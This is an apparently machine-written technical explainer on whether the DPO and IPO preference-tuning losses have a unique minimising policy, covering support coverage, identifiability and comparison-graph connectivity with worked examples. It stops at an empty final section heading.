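# When DPO and IPO Have a Unique Minimising Policy

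## What DPO and IPO minimise and what a unique answer would mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are methods for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". Each starts from an existing model and a fixed collection of judgements, and adjusts the model to minimise a single number, the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, after showing that unanimous judgements can remove the starting model's influence on DPO's result.

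The DPO or IPO loss can have exactly one minimising policy, infinitely many, or none. The data and the starting model often determine which case applies before training begins. People commonly speak of "the" policy that DPO or IPO produces, and in doing so they assume that there is exactly one minimiser.

### Prompts, responses and judgements

A language model takes a text, the prompt x, and produces another text, the response y. It generates the response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The product of these token probabilities is the model's probability for the whole response. For each prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, called a policy and written π(y|x). The set of possible responses is very large, but Azar and colleagues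 assume it is finite, and the same assumption holds below.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of preference data. The prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises telling the professor that you were busy. A judge prefers the polite draft, and the dataset gains one record (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing one. The record holds no score, so it doesn't show how much better the winner was.

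The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training, and the trained policy should stay close to it. The behaviour policy μ is the distribution that produced the responses shown to the judges. In the standard DPO recipe, both responses come from π_ref, so μ and π_ref are the same. In practice they often differ, as they did in the dialogue experiment in the paper that introduced DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from a large, unknown language model, and they made their own reference policy by fine-tuning a different model on the winning responses.

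To get from verdicts to something a computer can optimise, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model. This is the assumption that every response has a score r(y), its reward, and that

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win, and a reward difference of log 4, about 1.39, gives the better response an 80% chance of winning. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The model cannot represent cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, although human judgements sometimes contain them.

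### The objective with a provably unique solution

Both methods descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs in two stages. Developers fit a reward function to the judgements, and then search for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from π_ref. The second stage maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how far π has moved. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces. The positive number τ is the regularisation strength: the larger it is, the more a departure from π_ref costs. The prompt has dropped out of the notation because a policy that is free to choose its distribution for each prompt separately faces a separate problem for each prompt.

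For a given reward function, exactly one policy maximises J. Azar and colleagues include the short proof in an appendix. Let

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) and π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities π_r(y) sum to one. Now divide J by τ and collect everything under one logarithm:

J(π)/τ = Σ π(y) [r(y)/τ − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

= Σ π(y) log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / π(y))

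= Σ π(y) log(π_r(y)/π(y)) + log Z

= −KL(π ‖ π_r) + log Z.

Since Z does not depend on π, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π_r). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same distribution. This follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. So π_r is the unique maximiser of J.

The proof assumes a finite set of responses, a finite reward for each response and a positive τ. It assumes nothing about the data, because it takes the reward as given.

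### The two losses

Both losses become easier to read in terms of the log-ratio

u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

which is zero where training has left a response's probability alone, positive where it has raised it and negative where it has lowered it. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_r gives r(y) = τu(y) + τ log Z. The term τ log Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from any difference:

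r(y) − r(y′) = τ[u(y) − u(y′)].

Rafailov and colleagues substituted this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy now predicts the judge's verdict directly, with no separate reward function, and one can fit it by maximum likelihood. For one record the DPO loss is

−log σ(τ[u(y_w) − u(y_l)]).

IPO is derived from a different reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins needs an infinite reward advantage, so the KL term no longer limits the policy, however large τ is. Azar and colleagues therefore kept the KL term but replaced r(y) with the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ, which lies between 0 and 1. By the same algebra as before, the best policy has a log-ratio difference u(y) − u(y′) equal to the difference between these probabilities for y and y′, divided by τ. IPO fits that equation by least squares.

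A dataset contains single verdicts and no probabilities, so each record enters the sum in both orders: with the winner first and a target of 1/τ, and with the loser first and a target of 0. Write d for u(y_w) − u(y_l). The average of the two squares is

½[(d − 1/τ)² + d²] = (d − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term does not involve the policy. What remains is the sampled IPO loss,

(u(y_w) − u(y_l) − 1/(2τ))².

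Azar and colleagues prove that using verdicts in place of probabilities changes the loss only by a constant if both responses are independent draws from μ. This holds for the population loss, the average over the true distribution of prompts, pairs and verdicts. Training instead minimises the empirical loss, the average over the records in the dataset.

Suppose τ = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and π_ref gives the winner of a single pair a probability of 10% and the loser 20%. One trained policy gives them 30% and 15%. The log-ratios are log 3 and log 0.75, and their difference d is log 4, or 1.39. Another policy gives them 3% and 1.5%, so the log-ratios are log 0.3 and log 0.075, and d is again log 4. The DPO loss is 0.63 for both policies and the IPO loss is 13.1, compared with 0.69 and 25 for the untrained reference policy. Both policies thus count as the same improvement,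 although the second has cut the winner's probability to less than a third of what it was and raised the total probability of responses outside the pair from 70% to 95.5%. Where that probability goes doesn't affect either loss, because both losses depend on the policy only through d.

The difference d also measures change relative to π_ref, so it does not by itself determine which response the policy ranks higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the loser the higher probability. This happens whenever π_ref favours the loser by a factor of more than e^(1/(2τ)), which is about 148 at τ = 0.1.

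The notation for these formulas varies across the literature. Most DPO papers write β for τ, as Rafailov and colleagues do. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses β for 1/τ, so its IPO target of β/2 is the familiar 1/(2τ). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses β for τ in the KL-regularised objective but gives the IPO loss as (βd − 1)², which has its minimum at d = 1/β. This matches the usual target of 1/(2τ) only if β = 2τ, and reading β as τ doubles the target. Within a page, *TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses β to multiply the reward in the formula for the optimal policy, where it must be 1/τ, and to multiply the log-ratios in the DPO loss, where it must be τ.

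### Why uniqueness does not carry over

The KL-regularised objective has a unique optimiser, but it does not follow that the DPO loss has one, because the DPO loss is a different function. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) makes this inference in a lemma by treating DPO as a rewriting of the KL-regularised objective. The lemma states that the DPO loss has a unique stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero). This might still be true of that paper's data, but the uniqueness of the KL-regularised optimiser does not prove it.

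The uniqueness proof assumes a reward r(y) for every response, including responses that no judge saw. DPO has only verdicts on certain pairs, from which it must infer rewards. Azar and colleagues prove that if a reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the data, then the policy π_r built from it minimises the DPO loss, and that every minimising policy comes from such a reward. Suppose two reward functions both minimise the Bradley–Terry loss but differ only in the reward they assign to a response that no judge compared with anything. They produce different policies, so DPO has at least two minimisers, even though each policy is unique given its reward.

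The KL term does not break the tie in favour of the policy nearer to π_ref, because it is not in the loss. J contains a sum over all responses, so it penalises moving probability onto any unusual response, whereas the preference losses contain π_ref only through the log-ratios of responses in compared pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an extreme case for IPO, with three responses and a loss that constrains only the ratio between two of them. Some policies that minimise this loss have infinite KL(π ‖ π_ref), so J, the objective from which IPO came, takes its worst possible value, minus infinity.

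Other authors assume the missing condition. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that the population DPO loss may have several minimisers and assume that it has only one. Chen and colleagues assume that μ gives positive probability to every response, to avoid this kind of problem. Both approaches are reasonable, but anyone with a particular dataset has to check whether an assumption about μ holds.

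### What "unique" can refer to

A minimiser is a policy at which the loss attains its lowest value. Some losses have no minimiser, so the question of whether it is unique makes sense only once we know that one exists. If the dataset is a single pair and the same response always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling towards zero as d grows without reaching it, so DPO has no minimiser. The IPO loss on the same pair is a parabola in d with its minimum at d = 1/(2τ).

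If the policy can be chosen freely, any minimisers have the same d on every compared pair. Both losses are strictly convex in d, meaning that the loss at the midpoint of two different values of d is below the average of the losses at those values. If two minimisers differed in d on some compared pair, a policy halfway between them in log-ratios would have a lower loss than either, which is impossible. Minimisers can therefore differ only in values of d that the comparisons do not determine.

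If the comparisons leave none open, the policy is unique. Pick any response y₀ and suppose the data determine δ(y) = u(y) − u(y₀) for every y that π_ref can produce. The trained probabilities are π_ref(y) exp(u(y)), and for a policy that stays within those responses they must sum to one, so

exp(u(y₀)) × Σ π_ref(y) exp(δ(y)) = 1.

That equation fixes u(y₀), and with it the whole policy. Uniqueness then depends on whether the data determine all the differences, which depends on which responses μ can produce and whether chains of comparisons link them. Azar and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for IPO, for instance, requires μ and π_ref to cover the same responses.

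A quantity is identifiable if no two values of it produce the same distribution of data. The reward is never identifiable under the Bradley–Terry model, because adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between rewards, and so the preference probabilities, unchanged. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues observe that no unique reward function maximises the likelihood unless one fixes the reward of some reference response. This ambiguity does not affect the policy when every response to a prompt shares the same constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards which differ by a constant per prompt lead to the same π_r, since the constant cancels against Z, and that exactly one reward in each such family has the form τu(y) for a genuine policy. But if the data leave a separate constant free for some group of responses, changing that constant changes the policy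 by moving probability between that group and the rest.

The parameters that minimise the loss may not be unique even when the policy is. A tabular policy gives each response its own logit s(y) and sets π(y) proportional to exp(s(y)). Adding the same amount to all the logits for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, so the minimising logits are never unique. Han and colleagues remove this redundancy by restricting the parameters, which in the tabular case means making the rewards for each prompt sum to zero. Neural networks have many more such redundancies. For example, exchanging two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. These redundancies don't matter if we only want to know how the trained model will respond.

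Uniqueness of the policy matters statistically. Han and colleagues point out that proofs that an estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the truth as data accumulate, typically require the population loss to have a single minimiser. Without a single minimiser, more data of the same kind may not bring the policies from two training runs any closer together.

A training algorithm that moves in small steps can settle at a local minimum, a point no worse than its neighbours but possibly worse than some distant point. For a tabular policy, neither loss has suboptimal local minima. The log-ratio differences are linear in the logits, which makes both losses convex, and every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. A neural network's log-ratios are nonlinear in its weights, so this guarantee no longer holds, and a loss with a single best policy may still have suboptimal local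 minima in the space of weights.

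## Do the data and the reference policy cover the same responses?

The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique minimising policy when the behaviour policy μ has the same support as the reference policy π_ref. They also give an example with three responses in which μ covers fewer responses than π_ref and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. When a language model is trained on a finite dataset, the data always cover far fewer responses than π_ref.

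### The uniqueness theorem for IPO

Write q(y) for IPO's reward, the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. The intended policy is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(q(y)/τ) / Z,

with Z as before. The theorem concerns the population loss

L(π) = E[(u(y) − u(y′) − (q(y) − q(y′))/τ)²],

where y and y′ are independent draws from μ. Azar and colleagues assume that μ and π_ref have the same support, and they consider only policies that have this support too. They prove that L then has exactly one local minimum among those policies, that this is also the only global minimum, and that it is π*.

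Their simplest example has two responses, with μ and π_ref both uniform and y₁ always beating y₂. By convention, a response beats itself half the time. Since μ draws y₁ and y₂ equally often, q(y₁) = ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4, and similarly q(y₂) = 1/4. The formula gives π*(y₁) = σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. Every other policy that gives both responses positive probability has a higher loss.

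### How the proof works

The first step of the proof is to show that π* reaches the lowest possible loss. L is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. For π*, the log-ratio u(y) is q(y)/τ − log Z, and log Z cancels from every difference. Each square is then zero, so L(π*) = 0. This step already requires π_ref and μ to have the same support, because π* has the support of π_ref and the theorem covers only policies with the support of μ.

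To show that no other policy does as well, Azar and colleagues describe each policy by its logits s(y), one for each response in the shared support S. The normalising constant cancels from differences of log-ratios, so the loss becomes

L(s) = Σ μ(y)μ(y′)[s(y) − s(y′) − c(y, y′)]²,

where the sum runs over all pairs in S and c(y, y′) collects the terms that do not depend on s. Now start at any s and move a distance t in some direction v. Along this line L is a quadratic function of t, and the coefficient of t² is

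Σ μ(y)μ(y′)[v(y) − v(y′)]².

This is never negative, so L is convex in the logits and every local minimum in the logits is a global one.

Every weight μ(y)μ(y′) is positive, so the coefficient is zero only if v(y) = v(y′) for every pair. The only flat direction therefore adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. If two lists of logits both minimise L, then L is constant on the line between them, so the line runs in the flat direction and both lists give the same policy. The weights are products because the two responses are drawn independently. If the data contain only some of the pairs, equal supports are not enough to guarantee a unique minimising policy.

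The argument so far covers local minima in the logits, but the theorem is about local minima among policies, and L need not be convex in the probabilities. Suppose π is a local minimum among policies, so no policy within some small distance of it has a lower loss. The logits s(y) = log π(y) produce π. The map from logits to policies is continuous, so all logits close enough to s produce policies within that distance, and none of these policies has a lower loss than π. So s is a local minimum in the logits, and because L is convex in the logits, s is also a global minimum. Every policy with support S has logits, so π has the lowest loss of any such policy and must be π*.

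The restriction to policies with support S also matters. In the IPO example from *The Importance of Online Data*, μ equals π_ref and both cover only y₁ and y₂, but there are many minimisers because the paper also allows policies that give probability to y₃. The paper constructs a similar failure for DPO, in which the policy's implied rewards for y₁ and y₂ are each too low by the same small amount. These rewards are nearly right wherever π_ref gives any probability, but the probability missing from y₁ and y₂ goes to y₃, so KL(π ‖ π_ref) is infinite.

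DPO has a matching uniqueness result. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with some reward r. They show that π_r, the optimal policy for that reward, minimises the population DPO loss whatever μ is, and that it is the only minimiser if μ gives every response positive probability. Their formula for the gradient explains the role of μ. Apart from its sign, the derivative of the loss with respect to π(y) is

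2τ (μ(y)/π(y)) Σ μ(y′)[P(y beats y′) − σ(τ(u(y) − u(y′)))].

At π_r, every bracket is zero because the policy predicts each preference probability correctly. If μ(y) = 0, the derivative is zero for any value of π(y), so the loss does not constrain π(y).

### A response that no judge saw

The counterexample of Azar and colleagues has three responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, while μ gives 1/2 to y₁, 1/2 to y₂ and nothing to y₃. Suppose again that y₁ always beats y₂, and set τ = 1. As in the two-response example, q(y₁) = 0.75 and q(y₂) = 0.25. Half of the pairs drawn from μ contain the same response twice and contribute nothing to the loss, which leaves

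L(π) = ½ [0.5 − log(π(y₁)/π(y₂))]².

The paper prints a factor of 2 where this calculation gives ½, but the factor does not affect which policies minimise the loss. Every policy with π(y₁)/π(y₂) = e^0.5, or 1.65, has zero loss. The probability of y₃ appears nowhere in the formula. These five policies all minimise it:

| π(y₁) | π(y₂) | π(y₃) | When this is the intended policy π* |
|---|---|---|---|
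| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | Never |
| 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | If y₃ would lose every comparison with a draw from μ |
| 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | If y₃ would win half of them |
| 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.44 | If y₃ would win all of them |
| 0.0062 | 0.0038 | 0.99 | Never |

The formula for π* gives a single policy, but it depends on q(y₃), the rate at which y₃ would beat a draw from μ. No judge ever saw y₃, so the data would have the same distribution whether y₃ would win half its comparisons or all of them. This means that neither q(y₃) nor π* is identifiable. Collecting more judgements from the same μ would make the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂) more certain but would provide no information about y₃.

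Since q(y₃) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 1 this confines π*(y₃) to between 0.23 and 0.44, although the loss does not impose these limits. With weaker regularisation, the limits become nearly useless. At τ = 0.1, π*(y₃) could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.92. DPO has no such limits, because a Bradley–Terry reward can be any real number. If y₁ beat y₂ in 80% of comparisons, the DPO minimisers at τ = 1 would be all the policies with π(y₁) = 4π(y₂), and the intended probability of y₃ could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

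### When the data cover less than the reference policy

The example generalises to any number of responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show how to build new DPO minimisers from an old one. One multiplies the probabilities of all sampled responses by a common factor, then distributes the remaining probability over the unsampled responses in any way. The loss does not change, because the common factor cancels from every ratio in it. If π_ref can produce m responses that μ never produces, one can choose their m probabilities freely, provided they add up to less than one.

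Calandriello and colleagues use the same construction to point out that some DPO minimisers give almost no probability to any response the judges saw, including the ones they preferred, because the common factor can be arbitrarily small. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a related objection to IPO, arguing that there are almost always too few constraints to determine the optimal policy, so the KL regularisation fails as well.

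A similar result holds for off-policy bandits, where a learner must choose a policy from logs that show rewards only for the actions taken. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) describes a good policy with a true average reward of −0.1 and a bad one with −0.7. If the bad policy puts at least 60% of its probability on actions that never appear in the logs, the learner may choose it even with infinite data. The estimator there differs from DPO and IPO, but in both settings the missing information is about actions that the data-collecting policy never takes, so more data from that policy doesn't supply it.

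Allowing only policies that put all their probability on the support of μ restores uniqueness. The proof of the theorem then works as before, with S now denoting the support of μ. The unique minimiser gives each response y in S a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(q(y)/τ). This policy is π* conditioned on S, so the unsampled responses get probability zero and the other probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In the three-response example it is (0.62, 0.38, 0), whatever the value of q(y₃).

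The result is unique, but it is not π*. The conditioned policy falls short of the maximum of J by exactly τ log(1/π*(S)), where π*(S) is the total probability that π* gives to the sampled responses. This follows from the identity J(π)/τ = −KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z, derived earlier for a general reward. In the three-response example, the shortfall is 0.40 if y₃ would win half its comparisons and 0.59 if it would win them all. Both are large for a reward that ranges from 0 to 1.

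The shortfall is much larger for a language model. Suppose a prompt has two sampled responses, each 50 tokens long, and π_ref gives each a probability of e^(−100), which corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.14. At τ = 0.1 the exponential factor can multiply these probabilities by at most e^10, so π*(S) is at most 2e^(−90) and the shortfall is at least 8.9. J can never exceed 1 for IPO, so the restricted policy scores at most −7.9, while the untrained reference policy scores at least 0. The restricted policy is still the unique minimiser within its class, but it would be useless in practice because it could only repeat one of the two responses in the data.

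Theoretical work often makes this restriction by choosing a small response set from the start. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum when both μ and π_ref give positive probability to each of K candidate responses. Their experiments use four responses per prompt from HelpSteer, a public dataset of scored answers, and treat those K = 4 responses as everything the policy can produce, so the support condition holds by construction. This is a sensible way to study how the policy divides its probability among the four responses, but it doesn't show how much probability a language model would give to the four together.

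### When the data contain responses that the reference policy excludes

Suppose instead that μ produces a response y for which π_ref(y) = 0. The ratio inside u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) then has a zero denominator. If π(y) is also zero, the ratio is 0/0 and neither loss is defined on a pair containing y. If π(y) is positive, the log-ratio is infinite. When y is paired with a response whose log-ratio is finite, the IPO loss is then infinite, while the DPO loss is zero if y was preferred and infinite if it was not. We cannot count minimisers until we choose a convention for these cases.

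The KL-regularised objective J avoids this difficulty because its KL term rules out any policy that gives y positive probability, however often y would win. Kim and colleagues state that a DPO minimiser likewise gives a sampled response positive probability exactly when π_ref does. This holds if one fits the log-ratios first and then computes the policy as π_ref(y) exp(u(y)), because zero times any finite number is zero. The result depends on that convention, since a policy with π(y) > 0 has zero DPO loss on every pair in which y beats an ordinary response. Calandriello and colleagues avoid the problem in online DPO by drawing the responses from the optimal policy. That policy gives zero probability to every response that π_ref does, so the undefined terms never enter the loss.

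Each support can also contain responses that the other lacks. We then need a convention for the sampled responses that π_ref excludes, and the probabilities of the unsampled responses that π_ref allows remain free.

A language model almost never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the undefined case mostly arises in toy models and in systems that forbid certain tokens. Very small probabilities are common, however, especially when the responses come from people or from a different model. The log-ratios are then finite and the theory applies, but even perfect training may change little. If π_ref makes the loser 10^30 times as likely as the winner, a policy that meets the IPO target at τ = 0.1 still makes the loser nearly 10^28 times as likely.

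### Why a finite dataset always covers less

A language model computes a logit for each possible next token and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials of finite numbers are positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. The support of π_ref is therefore every sequence of tokens within the length limit, including nonsensical ones.

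With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. A dataset of N comparisons contains at most 2N different responses, or 340,000 for the 170,000 dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used, and usually only two per prompt. Training minimises the empirical loss, which replaces μ with the distribution of the recorded responses. For a prompt in the dataset, the support of this distribution contains only the responses recorded for that prompt. For any other prompt the support is empty, so the loss does not constrain the policy there if the policy can choose each prompt's distribution separately.

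The uniqueness theorem can still hold for the population loss. If μ is itself a language model and developers sample from it without restrictions, then μ also gives every sequence positive probability and the supports match. With many sampling methods, they do not match. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, so μ excludes most sequences however many samples developers draw. *The Importance of Online Data* says that data in practice commonly cover only part of the support of π_ref, because developers often collect the dataset in advance and because responses that are rare under π_ref are unlikely to be sampled.

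Even when the supports match and the population minimiser is unique, policies that fit almost equally well can be very different if some probabilities are tiny. *The Importance of Online Data* assumes that μ = π_ref and defines global coverage as the existence of a constant C such that π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C for every policy π and every response y. It shows that if DPO's implied rewards have mean squared error ε on responses drawn from π_ref, DPO's policy falls short of the optimum of J by at most a constant times C√ε. The condition covers every policy, including one that always gives the rarest response, so C must be at least one divided by the smallest probability in π_ref. If that probability is 10^(−100), the bound is informative only when ε is below roughly 10^(−200).

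*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports an experiment in which poor coverage may have mattered. The researchers collected a dataset with a strong policy, trained for 4,000 steps with online IPO (a variant that collects new judgements during training), and then ran ordinary IPO on that fixed dataset. They argue that if μ had full support, the minimiser should improve on the policy that produced the data, but performance barely rose as the trained policy moved away from its starting point. They attribute this to μ covering only a small part of the response space in practice. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, and a weak starting policy could also have contributed. The formula for π* guarantees a win rate against μ at least as high as the starting policy's, but it guarantees an improvement on μ only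 if the regularisation is weak enough.

All these conclusions about unsampled responses assume that each response's probability can be set separately. In a neural network, the same weights determine the probabilities of all responses, so fitting the sampled responses also changes the probabilities of the others. The minimiser that training reaches therefore depends on the network and the optimiser as well as the loss.

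## Are the compared responses connected to one another?

The uniqueness theorem for IPO assumes that both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. With enough data, judges therefore compare every response that μ can produce directly with every other. Real datasets often contain pairs that somebody chose. Such a dataset can include every response and still leave the minimising policy undetermined.

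Suppose π_ref gives four responses a probability of 1/4 each, and a dataset builder can roughly rank them from y₁ (best) to y₄ (worst). The builder pairs the best with the worst, and the two middle ones with each other. Judges always prefer y₁ to y₄ and y₂ to y₃. At τ = 0.1, a policy minimises the IPO loss if it makes y₁ about 148 (e^5) times as likely as y₄, and y₂ about 148 times as likely as y₃. One such policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.98 and y₂ 0.01, and another gives y₁ 0.01 and y₂ 0.98. The data include every response that π_ref can produce, but no judge compared y₁ or y₄ with y₂ or y₃.

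### The comparison graph

The comparison graph for a prompt has a node for each response and an edge between any two responses that judges compared. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, used the same graph to build rankings from incomplete data such as film ratings. A connected component is a largest set of responses linked to one another by chains of edges. The check for one prompt has three steps:

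1. List every response that π_ref can produce, whether or not it appears in the data.
2. Draw an edge between two different responses if the data contain at least one comparison of them. The number of comparisons and the winner don't matter here.
3. Count the components. A response without any edges is a component by itself.

The example has two components, {y₁, y₄} and {y₂, y₃}. Comparing y₁ with y₂ would join them. In general, K responses need at least K − 1 different pairs to form a single component, so four responses need at least three of the six possible pairs. Each prompt has its own graph, and these graphs don't need to be linked because the policy's probabilities sum to one separately for each prompt.

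### IPO as a least-squares fit

To see why the components matter, consider what IPO does with all the comparisons of one pair. Let p be the fraction that y wins against y′, and let d = u(y) − u(y′). A win for y contributes (d − 1/(2τ))² to the loss and a defeat contributes (d + 1/(2τ))². Their average is

p(d − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(d + 1/(2τ))² = (d − (2p − 1)/(2τ))² + p(1 − p)/τ².

The last term does not depend on the policy, so IPO pulls d towards a target of (2p − 1)/(2τ). This target is zero for evenly matched responses and 1/(2τ) if y always wins. At τ = 0.1, a win rate of 80% gives a target of 3.

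Now let n(y, y′) be the number of comparisons of y with y′, however the dataset builder chose them. Apart from a constant, the IPO loss over the whole dataset is proportional to

Σ n(y, y′)[u(y) − u(y′) − (2p(y, y′) − 1)/(2τ)]²,

with one term for each compared pair. This is a weighted least-squares problem in the log-ratios. We can ignore the requirement that the probabilities sum to one while solving it, because adding a constant to every log-ratio changes no difference and can restore the correct total afterwards.

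At a minimum, the derivative with respect to each u(y) is zero. Since n(2p − 1) is the number of wins minus the number of losses for y against y′, this gives one equation for each response:

Σ n(y, y′)[u(y) − u(y′)] = (wins of y − losses of y)/(2τ),

where the sum runs over y′. The matrix on the left is the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal contains the total number of comparisons for each response, and its entry for two different responses is −n(y, y′). The IPO minimisers thus depend on the data only through the number of comparisons of each pair and each response's wins minus its losses.

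Jiang and colleagues solve the same equations in a method now known as HodgeRank, which finds scores whose differences best match a table of pairwise preferences. One of their measures of preference is the share of voters who prefer the first item minus the share who prefer the second, which is 2p − 1. With this measure, IPO's log-ratios are HodgeRank scores divided by 2τ, plus a constant. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, a response's score is its average margin 2p − 1 against all responses, which is a form of the Borda count from voting theory.

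A least-squares problem of this kind always has a solution, even when no set of scores can match all the preferences. If y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, once each, then every response has as many wins as losses, so the right-hand sides are all zero and IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. The remaining loss measures how cyclic the preferences are, and Jiang and colleagues use it to judge how far to trust a ranking.

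The equations also recover the earlier uniqueness theorem. If the responses are independent draws from μ, then n(y, y′) is proportional to μ(y)μ(y′). Dividing the equation for y by μ(y) and the common factor leaves

u(y) − Σ μ(y′)u(y′) = (2q(y) − 1)/(2τ),

where q(y) is again the probability that y beats a draw from μ. Hence u(y) equals q(y)/τ plus a constant, which is the log-ratio of π*. With other pair counts, a connected graph still gives exactly one policy, but that policy may differ from π*.

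### How many dimensions remain free

If the comparison graph has c components, the minimising policies form a family with c − 1 free dimensions. To prove it, take two solutions of the Laplacian equations and let v be the difference between their log-ratios. The right-hand sides cancel, so

Σ n(y, y′)[v(y) − v(y′)] = 0 for every y.

Multiplying each equation by v(y) and adding them all gives Σ n(y, y′)[v(y) − v(y′)]² = 0, with one term for each compared pair. No term can be negative, so every term is zero. This means v has the same value at both ends of every edge, and therefore throughout each component. Conversely, adding a constant to all the log-ratios in one component changes none of the differences in the loss. Each component therefore has one free constant, and requiring the probabilities to sum to one removes one of these constants.

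In terms of probabilities, the data fix the ratio of any two responses in the same component. They therefore fix how the policy divides a component's total probability among its members. They say nothing about the totals themselves, which can be any c positive numbers that add up to one. If there is only one component, its total must be 1 and the policy is unique. (An uncompared response can also have probability zero, which adds a boundary to the family but no dimension.)

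The same count holds for DPO when a minimiser exists. Whether one exists depends on which responses won as well as on which pairs judges compared. The DPO loss is also strictly convex in d, so any two minimisers agree on d for every compared pair, and chains of comparisons then fix the differences within each component. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) cites work going back to 1957 for the corresponding result that the Bradley–Terry model is identifiable if and only if the comparison graph is connected.

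The count can also catch mistakes in small examples. Azar and colleagues describe an experiment with three responses in which the dataset, as printed, contains only one win for y_a over y_b and one for y_b over y_a. They report that DPO ignores the reference policy whatever the value of τ. However, the graph of the printed dataset has two components, and both losses reach their minimum at every policy that keeps the reference ratio of y_a to y_b. The reference policy is one of these, so training that starts there cannot lower either loss. The paper also singles out the pair (y_a, y_c) as unobserved, which suggests that the real dataset included a comparison of y_b with y_c that connected the graph.

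### One comparison per prompt

Many preference datasets have only one pair of responses for each prompt. If π_ref can produce K responses, the graph then has one edge and K − 2 isolated nodes, which makes K − 1 components and K − 2 free dimensions. For responses of 100 tokens, the data thus give one equation for about 10^470 unknown probabilities.

For IPO, the equation is

π(y_w)/π(y_l) = e^(1/(2τ)) π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l).

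If π_ref gives the winner 10% and the loser 20%, then at τ = 0.1 the trained policy must make the winner 74 times as likely as the loser. Their two probabilities can add up to anything between 0 and 1.

DPO has no minimiser if the only verdict is a single win, so the dimension count applies to DPO only when judges disagree about the pair. If the winner gets four votes out of five, DPO is minimised at d = log(4)/τ. At τ = 0.1, this multiplies the reference policy's winner-to-loser probability ratio by 4^10, or about a million. For the same votes, IPO multiplies it by e^3, or about 20. Both losses leave K − 2 dimensions free.

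More verdicts on the same pair make its win rate more accurate but don't remove any free dimensions. A new comparison removes one only if it joins two components. Comparing all six pairs among four responses leaves K − 4 free dimensions, the same number as comparing just three pairs that link all four. The other three pairs still help to average out errors in the verdicts and reveal cycles. No realistic number of comparisons reduces 10^470 by much.

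### When the graph is barely connected

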